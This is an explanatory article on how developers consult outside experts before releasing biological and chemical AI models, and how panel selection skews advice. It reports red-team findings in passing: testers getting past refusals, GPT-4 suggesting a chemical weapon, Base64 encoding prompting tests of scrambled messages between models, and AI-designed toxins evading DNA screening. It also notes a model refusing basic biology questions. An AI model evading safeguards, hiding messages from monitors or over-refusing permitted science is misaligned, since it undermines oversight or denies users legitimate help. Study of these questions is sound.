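# Consulting outside experts before releasing scientific AI: how to choose and question them without favouring enthusiasts

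## What a pre-release consultation is, and who counts as an enthusiast

Companies and university laboratories now build AI models that predict the shapes of proteins, read DNA sequences and propose new molecules. Some of them hold a pre-release consultation, which is an organised request for outside experts' judgments before the developer decides whether and how to release a model. They ask scientists and security specialists what good the model could do and what harm.

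Suppose a developer has trained a model that designs proteins, and the model does well on the standard tests. The developer can put the whole model online for anyone to download, let people use it under supervision, or keep it private. Many of the scientists who understand the model well enough to advise on this choice are protein designers themselves and would like to have the model.

### Open weights, managed access and no release

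A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it behaves (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). In an open-weight release, the developer publishes these weights. Developers usually release specialised biological models this way, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Biohub (2026), a research organisation co-founded by Priscilla Chan, made its protein-design models freely available in May. In its laboratory tests, between 36% and 88% of the small proteins designed bound their targets, depending on the target.

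Developers who release a model openly cannot recall it or control how it is used. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, Carter and Butchello (2026) point out that anyone with the full model can retrain it, remove its safeguards and pass it on.

Managed access means releasing a model to vetted users or through a controlled service, without giving out the model itself. The service is usually an API, which lets users send requests to a model that stays on the host's computers and lets the host watch for odd patterns of use. Carter and Butchello sort biological tools into four levels of risk. At the lowest, everyone may have the full model. At the highest, even API users must show a reason for wanting the tool, and the full model goes only to identifiable people with a specific project that needs it. Actual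 releases don't always fit these levels neatly. Google DeepMind lets anyone query a version of its protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 but lets academic and other non-commercial users download the weights. OpenAI limits its life-science model GPT-Rosalind to vetted developers and US government partners, as its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes.

Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, provides an example of no release at all. In February 2026 it announced a model called IsoDDE but kept it in-house, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*. The company has drug-development deals with three large pharmaceutical firms, so it had ample commercial reason to keep the model in-house whether or not anyone thought it dangerous.

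Withholding a model may delay imitators less than it seems to. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, could rebuild three biological tools. Each agent got the training data, twelve hours on one graphics processor, and either the published paper or only its abstract. All four agents roughly matched a closed-source molecular design tool at producing valid molecules, for about $13 an attempt. None clearly reproduced the most complex of the three tools. The tests covered one narrow function of each tool, and a real imitator would first have to find the training data. Even so, an expert who recommends withholding the protein model now has to say how long that would delay others.

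### Dual use and uplift

Scientific AI includes models built for research, such as those that design proteins, and general-purpose language models that scientists use in their work. Much of it is dual-use, meaning the same capability can serve good and harmful ends. Carter and Butchello cite tools that predict how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads. Vaccine developers want those predictions, but someone could also use them to design a more dangerous variant.

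Chatbots can refuse suspicious requests, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that biological models cannot recognise a user's intent or refuse. Their safety therefore depends largely on outside controls, and limits on access are among the first of these.

How much a release matters depends on uplift, the ability a model adds beyond what a person could do with existing tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes two ways AI could add to biological danger. It could lower the barrier, letting people with little training do what used to take an expert, and it could raise the ceiling, letting experts do what nobody could do before. A model might do a lot of one and almost none of the other, and a panel that answers only "is it dangerous?" will not distinguish between the two.

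Uplift is a comparison, so it also depends on what else is available. If a rival has already published an equally good protein-design model, releasing another adds little to anyone's ability. Advocates of release sometimes forget that the benefits are smaller for the same reason.

### How a consultation differs from other checks

Developers collect outside opinion in several ways, and the results answer different questions.

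Red teaming is testing in which people try to make a model fail or cause harm. It can show that a failure is possible, but it gives much less evidence of how often anyone would exploit the failure, or what the world would lose if the developer held the model back. In practice, red teaming and consultation overlap. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, counted specialist advice among the purposes of red teaming, and cited scientists who had assessed a model's ability to develop protocols for biology experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes "subject-matter expert probing", in which specialists try out their own biological scenarios on a model, then fill in a survey scoring how much it would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The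 company distinguishes this from red teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards. By the definition above, asking experts to judge uplift before a launch is consultation.

Peer review checks whether a developer's evidence supports its scientific claims. Journal referees might confirm that the protein model designs working proteins without considering who should have it. That confirmation can even add to the worry, since a model with laboratory-tested designs is more useful to everyone, including people who would misuse it.

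A product trial tests whether the intended users get what they want. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a blog post on bede.im, describes an informal one. A researcher asked several language models a question about preparing clinical samples and had a colleague, an expert molecular biologist, grade the answers. Two open-weight models scored 85%, one of Anthropic's scored 75%, and a newer Anthropic model refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. These results are useful to a developer whose safeguards are blocking ordinary science, but the grades don't show what a malicious user would gain.

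Public participation brings in people without specialist credentials. They have as much right as anyone to a view on how much risk is worth taking for a given benefit, a question that expertise in virology does not settle. Most public exercises in AI so far have been another kind of testing. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a 2024 event, open to all US residents who applied, in which participants tried to break the safeguards of three language models. Ahmad and colleagues list gathering public views on how models should behave as work that red teaming does not do.

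A consultation can also add judgment about things nobody has measured yet, such as how likely misuse is, which restrictions would stop it, and what research would go faster. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, credits one developer for bringing outside experts into its work on threat scenarios but adds that this "does not constitute validation", because the experts should also have reviewed the final versions. The same review quotes a developer's remark that experts still diverge considerably on how AI capabilities will develop and when. With that much disagreement, a consultation's conclusions can depend on who is invited.

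### Who counts as an enthusiast

An enthusiast is an expert who expects to gain from a release or who favoured it before seeing the evidence. Calling someone an enthusiast is not an accusation. Three properties tend to occur together in enthusiasts, and it helps to consider each separately.

One is a stake in the release. Money is the most obvious kind, but scientists can gain in other ways. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who is working on fully open-source versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE a major advance and regretted that "we know nothing of the details". Disclosing them would help his work, though his assessment may still be sound. Being consulted can also create a stake. Ahmad and colleagues warn of "picking early winners", because testers with their own research or business interests see a model before their competitors do.

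An expert's stake also depends on how the AI is released. A scientist at a famous institute might do better under managed access than under open weights, because the institute will pass the vetting and smaller rivals may not. Carter and Butchello report that tests of legitimacy often favour users at established, well-resourced institutions. Organisers would therefore learn more by asking experts whether they stand to gain from each option than by asking only whether they stand to gain from release.

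Another property is a favourable prior view. Some scientists hold that research tools should be open as a matter of principle; *Beyond the Binary* complains that people often treat openness "as a goal in itself". Someone can hold that view with nothing to gain. Prior views can also be quite specific. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews with biosecurity specialists by a careers-advice non-profit, one expert dismissed the idea that chatbots widen access to dangerous biology as "hyperbolic sci-fi stories". The same person was worried enough about protein-design tools to want government money for better screening of DNA orders "yesterday". Anyone who filed this expert as a sceptic about AI risk would have been wrong about the protein model. (The interviews predate today's models, and the opinion of chatbots may well have changed.)

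The last property is daily use of such tools. This alone does not make anyone an enthusiast, and many daily users have no opinion on release policy. But people who rely on a tool usually want the next one, and restrictions affect them directly. The bede.im post opens with a complaint about an inconsistency that an occasional user would probably have missed: Anthropic's safeguards had blocked test questions as basic as what a *k*-mer is (a short stretch of DNA letters), while the same model freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses in the same week.

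A virologist who would use the protein model in her own laboratory but fears what others would do with it counts as an enthusiast, because she expects to gain from its release. The label describes her stake and does not predict her answer, though it sounds wrong for someone who may vote against release. If she advises against release, she is arguing against her own interest, which is some reason to listen to her. If she recommends managed access for laboratories like hers, that advice serves both her interest and her fear, so the organisers have less to go on. They can only tell these situations apart if they have recorded her stake and her prior view separately.

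The other case is a critic who runs a research group on AI-enabled biological weapons and whose grants depend on the danger being real. He meets no part of the definition of an enthusiast, since he does not gain from release, never favoured it, and may hardly use the tools. Yet he has a stake in the panel's answer, just as a company founder does. Someone could defend him by saying that he may have taken up the work because he had good evidence of the danger, and the grants followed, but the same defence applies to a founder who may have built a protein design company because the evidence for its benefits was good.

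### Biased people and biased panels

A panel can be badly skewed even if none of its members is biased, so excluding biased individuals is not enough. Suppose that of a hundred honest, careful and qualified experts, forty would publish the protein model's weights and sixty would restrict access. If eight members of a ten-person panel come from the forty, the panel will report 80% support for open weights, double the level among the experts it is meant to represent. Asking members to declare their financial interests might not reveal the skew, because all ten might have none to declare.

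A panel's membership can change its result. *The impact of patient preferences and costs* describes a panel that rated whether spinal manipulation was appropriate for patients with chronic back pain, first at home and then at a meeting. The average rating fell between the two rounds. The researchers traced the whole fall to the absence of one panellist who had consistently given higher ratings; the others had not become more sceptical as a group. There is no sign that the absent panellist was biased.

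Some medical panels try to deal with this when they choose their members. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* describes nine-person panels at the research organisation RAND, which have five academics and four practising clinicians so that no specialty dominates. However, even members from nine different specialties could all want the treatment approved.

Conversely, the biases of two members with opposite stakes may roughly cancel out in the panel's average, but only if they are similar in size, which organisers can rarely check. Bias in a person and bias in a panel therefore need separate treatment. Disclosure and recusal address personal bias, while panel bias depends on whom the organisers invite and who accepts, a problem statisticians call selection bias.

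### The lean towards alarm

A panel can just as easily tilt the other way. If the developer recruits mainly from people who study biological threats, it may hear too much about danger and too little about benefit. Such people don't all agree. One specialist interviewed by 80,000 Hours described the current talk as "a little too alarmist", while another said that work expected to take decades, such as designing novel pathogens, might become feasible in months or years. Still, neither people who look for threats professionally nor people who look for drugs are likely to hold an average view of the threats.

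Exaggerating a model's dangers harms people, though they are harder to identify. Biohub says that developing a single preclinical candidate for an antibody-type drug usually takes three to four years, and that its model can do much of the initial search computationally in days. These are the developer's claims about its own product, but if they are even partly right, keeping a comparable model from researchers because of inflated fears would delay treatments.

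Developers should account for the irreversibility of releasing open weights when they decide whether to release, but experts should leave it out of their risk estimates. A developer can release a withheld model later but cannot recall open weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes every step before release more important, which is a serious argument for tolerating alarm among experts. But if panellists privately round a 1% risk up to 5% because the stakes are high, and the developer then applies its own safety margin to the 5%, the same caution is counted twice and nobody can see how much of it there is.

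Enthusiasts are still worth consulting because they know what the tools can do, including when a good score means nothing. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found that one agent had matched the most complex tool's score by looking up known protein structures instead of designing new ones. Another agent's two best attempts reached about 60% of the tool's score, but nearly all of their protein backbones lacked beta sheets, the flat, pleated regions found in 98 of 100 backbones from the real tool. A panel without people who work with proteins might have taken the first result for a successful copy and the second for a decent start.

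Daily users know far less about how someone would turn a design into a weapon and where that person would get stuck. Carter and Butchello want any full risk assessment to include this knowledge, but say many developers have no access to the people who have it. The developer of the protein model needs to consult both these people and daily users, but has probably met only daily users.

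## Consultations before the release of biology models

In 2020, DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, was preparing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, for a biennial prediction contest called CASP. Its staff could see that the model was likely to do well, and they had to decide how to share it. By their own account, many of the risks and opportunities lay in areas where they lacked strong expertise.

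### AlphaFold 2

*How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind sought advice from over 30 "field leaders" in biology research, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields. It lists three questions DeepMind was asking itself: how AlphaFold could speed up biology, what unintended consequences it might have, and how to share it responsibly. It does not report what DeepMind asked the experts.

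The advice had its clearest effect on low-confidence predictions. AlphaFold gives each part of a predicted structure a confidence score, and DeepMind had considered leaving out predictions with low scores, but the experts persuaded it to keep them. A biologist who sees a low score knows to use another method for that part of the protein, but she learns much less from a gap in the database. The experts also advised on how to display the scores, and the public database now labels areas of high and low confidence. Only people who would work with the predictions were likely to give this advice, and DeepMind could check their reasoning without having to trust them.

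The advice on access is harder to weigh. Many of the experts "argued strongly" that AlphaFold would do most good if it were free and widely available. DeepMind then published the code and, with a European public research institute, a free database that grew from the proteins of the human body to over 200 million structures. By September 2022, hundreds of thousands of people in more than 190 countries had used the database and the code, so the experts were right about the demand. But biologists who recommend free access would also benefit from it themselves. "Many" out of thirty-odd people could mean twelve or twenty-eight, and Kavukcuoglu and colleagues do not break the figure down by field or report whether anyone disagreed. Their account leaves open the possibility that all the biosecurity specialists had doubts about free access.

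DeepMind says it was cautious about possible harm at first and grew more confident as it talked to the experts. It concluded that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to do harm with proteins, because many practical barriers remained, but that future advances would need careful evaluation. As of September 2022, the company knew of no misuse. This only weakly supports the forecast, because a company rarely learns what people do with software they have downloaded.

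The experts also pressed DeepMind to give hands-on help to underfunded fields such as neglected tropical diseases. DeepMind later partnered with a non-profit that develops drugs for Chagas disease and leishmaniasis. A panel of only well-funded structural biologists might not have thought to ask for such help.

A committee of DeepMind staff, which meets every two weeks to review projects, then endorsed the release plan. Company staff also wrote the account of the consultation, which appeared more than a year after the release.

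### AlphaFold 3 and its missing code

AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. Griffin, Howard and colleagues report in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* that DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts, in fields ranging from DNA synthesis to virology and national security, about the potential benefits and risks. The figure covers the whole development of AlphaFold, and the company dates its biosecurity work to 2020. It may therefore include the thirty who advised on AlphaFold 2, and the number who gave an opinion on AlphaFold 3 could be much smaller. Neither account mentions whether the experts tried the model, as OpenAI's outside testers had done with GPT-4.

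DeepMind staff and some of the outside experts wrote an ethics and safety assessment, which an internal council reviewed. They compared AlphaFold 3 with what anyone could already obtain, including other AI tools and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of around 200,000 experimentally determined structures. The company concluded that the model brought no "material uplift in risk" over other readily available structure-prediction tools.

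This is the company's conclusion. Griffin and colleagues say they based it partly on the consultations, but they don't say how many of the experts shared it. The choice of comparison also matters, because when AlphaFold 3 appeared, the best free tools for predicting structures already included DeepMind's own AlphaFold 2. Each model in a series can add little to the one before, even if the series as a whole adds a lot. Advisers who had followed AlphaFold since 2020 could have compared the new model with the tools available before the series began, but the published assessment doesn't include that comparison.

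Griffin and colleagues also write that most publications on AI and biosecurity dwell on risks, and that they would like to help correct the imbalance. They may be right about the literature, but readers are then learning what fifty experts thought from people who say they want to write more about benefits. They do report opposing views. Some practitioners fear that protein-design tools will make misuse easier, and others reply that the work remains technically hard. But they attribute these views to practitioners in general, so it's unclear whether the people DeepMind consulted were divided in the same way.

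DeepMind's one visible concession to biosecurity was to block a small number of viral protein sequences on the free AlphaFold Server, through which scientists first used the model. The company presented the block as a trial for more powerful future models and did not credit any expert with the idea.

The loudest objection to AlphaFold 3 was mainly about access to its code, not weapons. *Nature* published the paper without the code, although its policy requires authors to make code promptly available. Ten scientists wrote to the editors that the paper failed the research community's standards of being "usable, scalable, and transparent". Johnson (2024) reports in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* that more than 1,000 people had signed the letter by 28 May. Johnson, a doctoral student in computational protein engineering who had a use for the code himself, complained that nobody outside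 the company could verify the results. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, told a *Nature* reporter that the company had to balance scientific access against the ability of its spin-off Isomorphic Labs to pursue commercial drug discovery. After the letter, Kohli promised a version for academics within six months, and DeepMind released the code that November.

The members of a biosecurity panel probably knew enough to foresee this, since virologists also publish in *Nature* and know what it expects of authors. But someone who has been asked about pathogens is unlikely to volunteer a view on journal policy. The experts consulted on AlphaFold 2 had also already warned DeepMind how strongly scientists felt about free access. Kohli's explanation suggests that the company made the trade-off knowingly. If so, better foresight from the panel would have changed nothing, because DeepMind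 was holding the code back for a commercial reason and, as far as outsiders can tell, had not asked the panel about it.

Johnson argues that reproducibility can also help security, because outsiders who can rebuild a model can discover security concerns that its makers missed. A security specialist could have argued for access to the code for that reason, or against it because people who would misuse the code would get it too.

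The thin public account of the consultation then added to the confusion. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to suggest to reporters that biosecurity was a reason for publishing without open code. Johnson looked for a statement from DeepMind saying so and found only a line in the press release about its work with 50 experts. If anything, the finding of no material uplift suggests that biosecurity was not a reason to withhold the code, although DeepMind did not specify whether the finding covered a downloadable model or only the server. If DeepMind had published the questions it asked the experts and a summary of their answers, nobody would have needed to guess whether the experts had advised against releasing the code.

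DeepMind had handled an earlier model differently. In 2023 it published the code of AlphaMissense, which helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases, but withheld parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses. Johnson, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the company's responsible-AI team and one anonymous outside biosafety expert assessed that decision. One outside expert is very few, but the public at least knows which decision the expert assessed. DeepMind's more recent statements are no more detailed. *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), by Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, says that external partners help the companies understand threats and test their models, but does not say how many partners there are or who they are.

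### ESM3 and Evo 2

The start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a model that designs proteins, in June 2024. Its researchers had used the model to make a new fluorescent protein whose sequence was only 58% similar to that of the closest known one. The company's announcement, *ESM3*, includes a framework for responsible development, with promises to evaluate risks rigorously before deployment and to keep government and civil society informed, but it doesn't describe an outside panel. However, according to the technology news site The Decoder, the team said that experts had tested the model for safety and found that the benefits of release outweighed the risks.

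This verdict is almost impossible to use because "benefits outweigh risks" combines two estimates, and a reader can't tell whether the experts thought the danger was tiny, or considerable but worth accepting. It also matters which version they judged, because EvolutionaryScale released a small version with 1.4 billion parameters and planned to offer the much larger models, of up to 98 billion, through an API. The company removed virus-related data from the small version's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It did not explain whether the experts had asked for these removals, or whether they had tested the model before or after them.

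The people who made the promises have since changed employers. *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (Rosetta Commons, 2026) reports that Biohub recruited the ESM team. The team built Biohub's open protein-design models. A company's framework does not automatically apply to its former staff's work at a new employer.

The Arc Institute has named an expert who helped with the release of Evo 2, a model of DNA. The institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, and the chipmaker Nvidia released the model in February 2025 with several university partners. They had trained it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from more than 128,000 genomes, leaving out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. They published the weights, the code and the training data. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), Tina Hernandez-Boussard,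 a professor of medicine at Stanford, and members of her laboratory helped the team to develop and release the model responsibly.

Hernandez-Boussard is also a co-author of the Evo 2 paper. Readers can look up her field and her other work, which they can't do for any of DeepMind's fifty experts. But as a co-author she shares the credit if the model succeeds, so she was only partly an outsider. If a pre-release consultation requires outside experts, the developers' announcements do not show that Evo 2 had one.

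Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, in an update from March 2026, reports that excluding the data weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. In red teaming, its attempts to generate the proteins of disease-causing viruses were "effectively random". Later work has questioned how long the effects of such exclusions last, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that evaluations should allow for abilities a model might gain from additional data. By the time of the update, people had downloaded Evo 2 more than 88,000 times from one site alone, so the developers could no longer restrict access if they changed their minds.

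Some developers publish their own judgment instead. *Protein Set Transformer*, which describes a model trained on viral proteins, rates the model's biosecurity risk as low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. The developers have an obvious interest in that answer, but they give a reason and a number that a sceptical virologist can dispute. Outsiders can't dispute the reasoning of ESM3's unnamed experts because they haven't seen it.

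The table sets out what the developers' announcements disclosed about outside advice; for ESM3 it also draws on press coverage.

| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 | ESM3 | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers | Over 30 | More than 50 over the project's life | "Experts", no number | One professor and members of her laboratory |
| Names | None | None | None | The professor, a co-author |
| Ties to the developer or stake in release | Not given | Not given | Not given | Co-authorship; nothing further |
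| Questions put to them | Not given | "Potential benefits and risks", no wording | Not given | Not given |
| Votes or dissent | "Many" for free access, no count | Not given | One overall verdict | Not given |
| Changes credited to them | Low-confidence predictions kept; help for neglected diseases | None specified | None specified | General help with responsible development |

### The dispute over AI-designed viruses

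In September 2025, Samuel King, a doctoral student at Stanford, his supervisor Brian Hie and their colleagues reported that Evo models had designed complete genomes for bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria. Doctors hope to use phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The team modelled its designs on a phage that biologists have studied for almost a century and that infects only the bacterium *E. coli*. It built 285 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) reports that all 16 grew on two related laboratory strains and on none of six others.

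*Science* published the study on 6 August 2026 with a commentary by Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University. They wrote that AI can now compose viral genomes, but that the governance "to safely steer it" does not exist. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* quotes their view that nobody should use the technique to generate pathogens that infect humans, animals or plants. They called the exclusion of human viruses from the training data "commendable" but also wanted new oversight, possibly including policies from the US National Institutes of Health and the World Health Organization, according to Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*.

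So they mainly criticised governments and scientific bodies, and said little against the authors. Hanke told Zimmer (2026), a reporter for the New York Times, that the team deserved credit for its precautions because "they don't get any guidance from anywhere". The NIH had just issued a policy against research that makes biological agents more harmful, but said it does not prohibit work done purely on computers unless that work involves an "entity of concern". Hanke noted that there is no agreed way to judge whether a virus that has never existed qualifies.

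The team defended its work as safe and its method as difficult. King said in Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* that the method takes a lot of expertise and time and "doesn't currently lower the barrier" to more dangerous uses. King thought anyone who wanted to make a deadly virus would find older methods easier. Hie told Zimmer that the team had left out viruses of animals, plants and fungi as well as human ones because "we just wanted to be extra careful". Drug Target Review reports that the team also called in its paper for expert oversight throughout the design of a genome, a position close to that of Inglesby and Hanke.

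Hernandez-Boussard, who had consulted on the safety of the models, sounded more worried than her co-authors. She warned Live Science that once models have training data "they can override safeguards". Arc Institute had stated flatly that Evo cannot generate human viral sequences and that the exclusions prevent both accidental and intentional misuse. Co-authorship evidently did not stop her from voicing her concern, but someone who read only the institute's account would not have learned of it. Developers should therefore let advisers publish their conclusions in their own words, even when the developer's summary is honest.

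Other specialists disagreed about what the study had shown. The pseudonymous blogger eukaryote (2026), who has academic training in phages, compared the result in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* to a chatbot reciting a slightly altered version of a famous poem that it had been trained on many times. Eukaryote still wants the research to stop "while we're ahead". Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist in Barcelona, took the achievement more seriously but worried less about it, since researchers must test such designs one at a time and most fail. Organisers who asked these two only how impressive the technology was would have placed them on the wrong sides of the debate about restricting it.

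Experts also disagreed about openness. An opinion article from the BMJ Group's *Developments in AI designed viruses* argues that such research must be done in the open. In Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, engineers who work on vaccine manufacturing see good reasons to continue the phage work, but point out that Evo 2's open release makes its later use harder to control. Pappas's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reports that Doni Bloomfield, a law professor who works on biosecurity, would restrict the most sensitive training data to approved users. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that nobody yet knows how training data translate into a model's abilities. This is a problem for anyone who relies on restricting data, including Bloomfield and the Evo team.

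All of this came too late to serve as a consultation. When the commentary appeared, the phage study had been public for eleven months and Evo 2 for about eighteen, and other researchers had already adapted the phage study's model to new tasks.

### Wrong forecasts, unasked questions and absent viewpoints

When people complain that a consultation missed something, they may mean that the experts made a wrong forecast. They may also mean that the developer never asked the experts the question that turned out to matter, or that the panel lacked anyone with the viewpoint needed to see the problem.

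Wrong forecasts are the hardest kind of miss to find in these four cases, though they are the easiest to understand. The AlphaFold 2 experts apparently expected that the model would not make harm "meaningfully easier", but no published account specifies how much easier would count as meaningful, or by when. The statement that ESM3's benefits outweigh its risks also lacks a threshold and a date. Because no developer published a probability from its advisers, nobody can show whether these experts were right or wrong, which is unfair to good panels.

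The consultations on Evo 2 may have left out the question of who should oversee the design of whole viral genomes. The developers' published safety checks tested how well the model handled human viruses, and it did poorly, as they had intended. But the argument in August 2026 was mostly about oversight, which no test of the model could settle. The question was foreseeable, since Arc Institute writes that designing a complete genome had been a goal since before the first Evo model existed. Hernandez-Boussard or her colleagues may well have raised it in private, but the institute does not mention it in its announcements.

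Reactions to the phage study show how a viewpoint can be missing even when nobody has excluded it. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* gathered comments for journalists from six scientists, including García Ojalvo. All six worked in microbiology, phage research, or systems or synthetic biology, and only three mentioned biosafety, so a journalist who relied on them would have learned a lot about phages but little about biosecurity. One of the warmest comments came from Marc Güell, whose laboratory regularly uses the Evo team's tools and who did not say whether he had conflicts of interest. Simon Jackson, who leads a phage therapy group, declared none. Jasna Rakonjac also declared none, but added that she did not work on phage therapy and did not know the authors, which suggests she considered both facts relevant.

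In a study published in October 2025, Microsoft researchers found that AI-designed toxic proteins could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Before publishing, they alerted trusted experts and professional organisations, and worked with them to patch the software. Specialists in AI or protein design could hardly have written the patches without people who knew the screening software. Even with the patches, an average of 3% of potentially dangerous sequences still got through, Live Science reports. The researchers also restricted access to the sensitive data, and anyone who wants it must now apply to an independent biosecurity organisation.

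It is often unclear whether a consultation left out a question or a viewpoint. In the AlphaFold 3 code dispute, DeepMind left out a question if its fifty experts included people who routinely rerun other groups' models but it asked them only about misuse. If there were no such people, the panel lacked a viewpoint. If someone did warn the company and it went ahead for commercial reasons, the panel missed nothing. Recruiting more widely won't help much if the new members get the same narrow questions, and better questions will achieve little if nobody on the panel has a reason to care about the answers. To find out which remedy it needs, a developer has to keep a record of whom it asked, what it asked them, and what it did with the answers.

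## Expert testing of general-purpose models in biology and chemistry

Companies that build general-purpose language models often let outside experts use a model before they give their views. A chemist with early access to a chatbot can ask it for help with something dangerous and check the answer, rather than guess whether it would help.

DeepMind's advisers gave opinions on how to share AlphaFold, while hands-on testers mostly report what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. A tester's hopes or fears about the release have less influence on such a report, because someone else can often repeat the test. But the developer usually decides what to test, so its own bias can affect the results even if every tester is scrupulous.

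### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside testers the same month. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), more than 50 experts took part. The company chose areas to test based partly on risks already seen in language models and partly on users' interests, then looked for people with research or work experience in those areas. Chemistry and biological risk were two of the 13 fields it listed, which also included law, education and cybersecurity, so perhaps only a handful of the experts worked on either.

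The testers used early versions of GPT-4 with few safeguards, and later versions with safeguards still in development. OpenAI did not focus on the base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, because the testers found it hard to get useful results from it.

For *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times report, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of GPT-4's testers. Each tester spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, connected GPT-4 to outside sources such as scientific papers and found that the combination could suggest a possible chemical weapon and somewhere to have it made. White's research interests include AI and drug design, so he had an obvious use for the model. He told Murgia that it would help people do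 chemistry "faster and more accurately", but he also saw a significant risk of dangerous chemistry.

An interview would probably not have produced this finding. A chemist who had never used GPT-4 might have guessed that it knew some toxicology, but White's result came from combining the model with other tools. Other testers also found things that are hard to predict from a description. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, compared answers in English and Farsi and found more invented names, numbers and events in the Farsi ones. Lauren Kahn, who tested the model for military and security risks, was surprised that it initially gave such detailed help with a cyberattack. Over months of testing, Kahn and other security testers saw the answers become considerably safer.

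OpenAI wrote that choosing testers by research or work experience had favoured certain backgrounds, such as higher degrees and jobs in industry. The testers also typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. Murgia reports that Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African among them. OpenAI thought the selection had probably affected how the testers interpreted some risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It added that its way of finding researchers probably favoured risks already "top of mind" in academia and at AI firms.

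Few developers have published anything comparable to OpenAI's statement about its GPT-4 testers. However, the statement covers only the testers' backgrounds, not whether they wanted GPT-4 released or expected to gain from it. OpenAI also published it in the month of the launch, when it was too late to recruit anyone else.

### OpenAI's written method

In November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues described how OpenAI organises outside testing. The company's own teams generally first decide what to test, because they have seen the early results and know what abilities to expect. Ideally, they state a hypothesis for each area of testing about what the harm would be, who would suffer it and who would cause it. Outside testers can then narrow or widen the areas.

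The testers may be individual specialists, academic groups or firms that sell testing, and OpenAI varies the mix to suit the product. For GPT-4, it gave priority to expertise in the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more interested in expertise in misleading images.

Ahmad and colleagues also explain why the version given to testers matters. A version without safeguards shows what someone could do after getting past them, but it can be awkward to use and doesn't represent the product. A nearly finished version shows whether the safeguards work, though it may still lack the monitoring that OpenAI applies to real accounts. Testing after release covers all of this, but by then the public has the model. An expert's statement that a model is dangerous or safe is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer discloses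 which version the expert used.

Testers record each request, the model's answer, the type of problem and a risk rating, which may be a number or low, medium or high. They also explain how they chose the rating. OpenAI can turn these records into automated tests for later models. For example, testers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as ordinary characters. OpenAI then built tests of whether the model could write a scrambled message that another model could read.

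OpenAI's staff then decide which recorded answers break the company's policies, and whether to write a new policy where none applies. Ahmad and colleagues accept that testers and companies may disagree about what is safe. They write that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds", meaning limits set by someone other than the developer. Without them, a company can test its model well and still decide for itself how bad a result to accept.

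The method is also expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that organisations with fewer resources may not be able to use it at scale. These could include many of the university groups that build biological AI models. As models improve, testers need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous. Fewer people are then qualified, and they are increasingly people who work in the field, who are also the most likely to want the model.

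### Anthropic's move towards controlled trials

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a six-month project in which the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts. Anthropic did not name the experts or disclose how many there were or what they were paid. The company and the experts first agreed on threat models, which describe how harm could occur. They considered which information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how often the model would have to be right. The required accuracy matters because a single alarming answer may be harmless if an attacker needs twenty correct ones in a row.

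The experts then learned to get past the model's refusals, using a secure connection without the monitoring that covers public users. They found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed information at an expert level, though infrequently in most of the areas studied, and that larger models did so more often. Anthropic judged that the effect on a malicious user was probably small but growing quickly, and warned that without safeguards the risks could become real within two to three years. It also changed its training and added filters, so later events cannot show whether its warning about an unprotected model was right.

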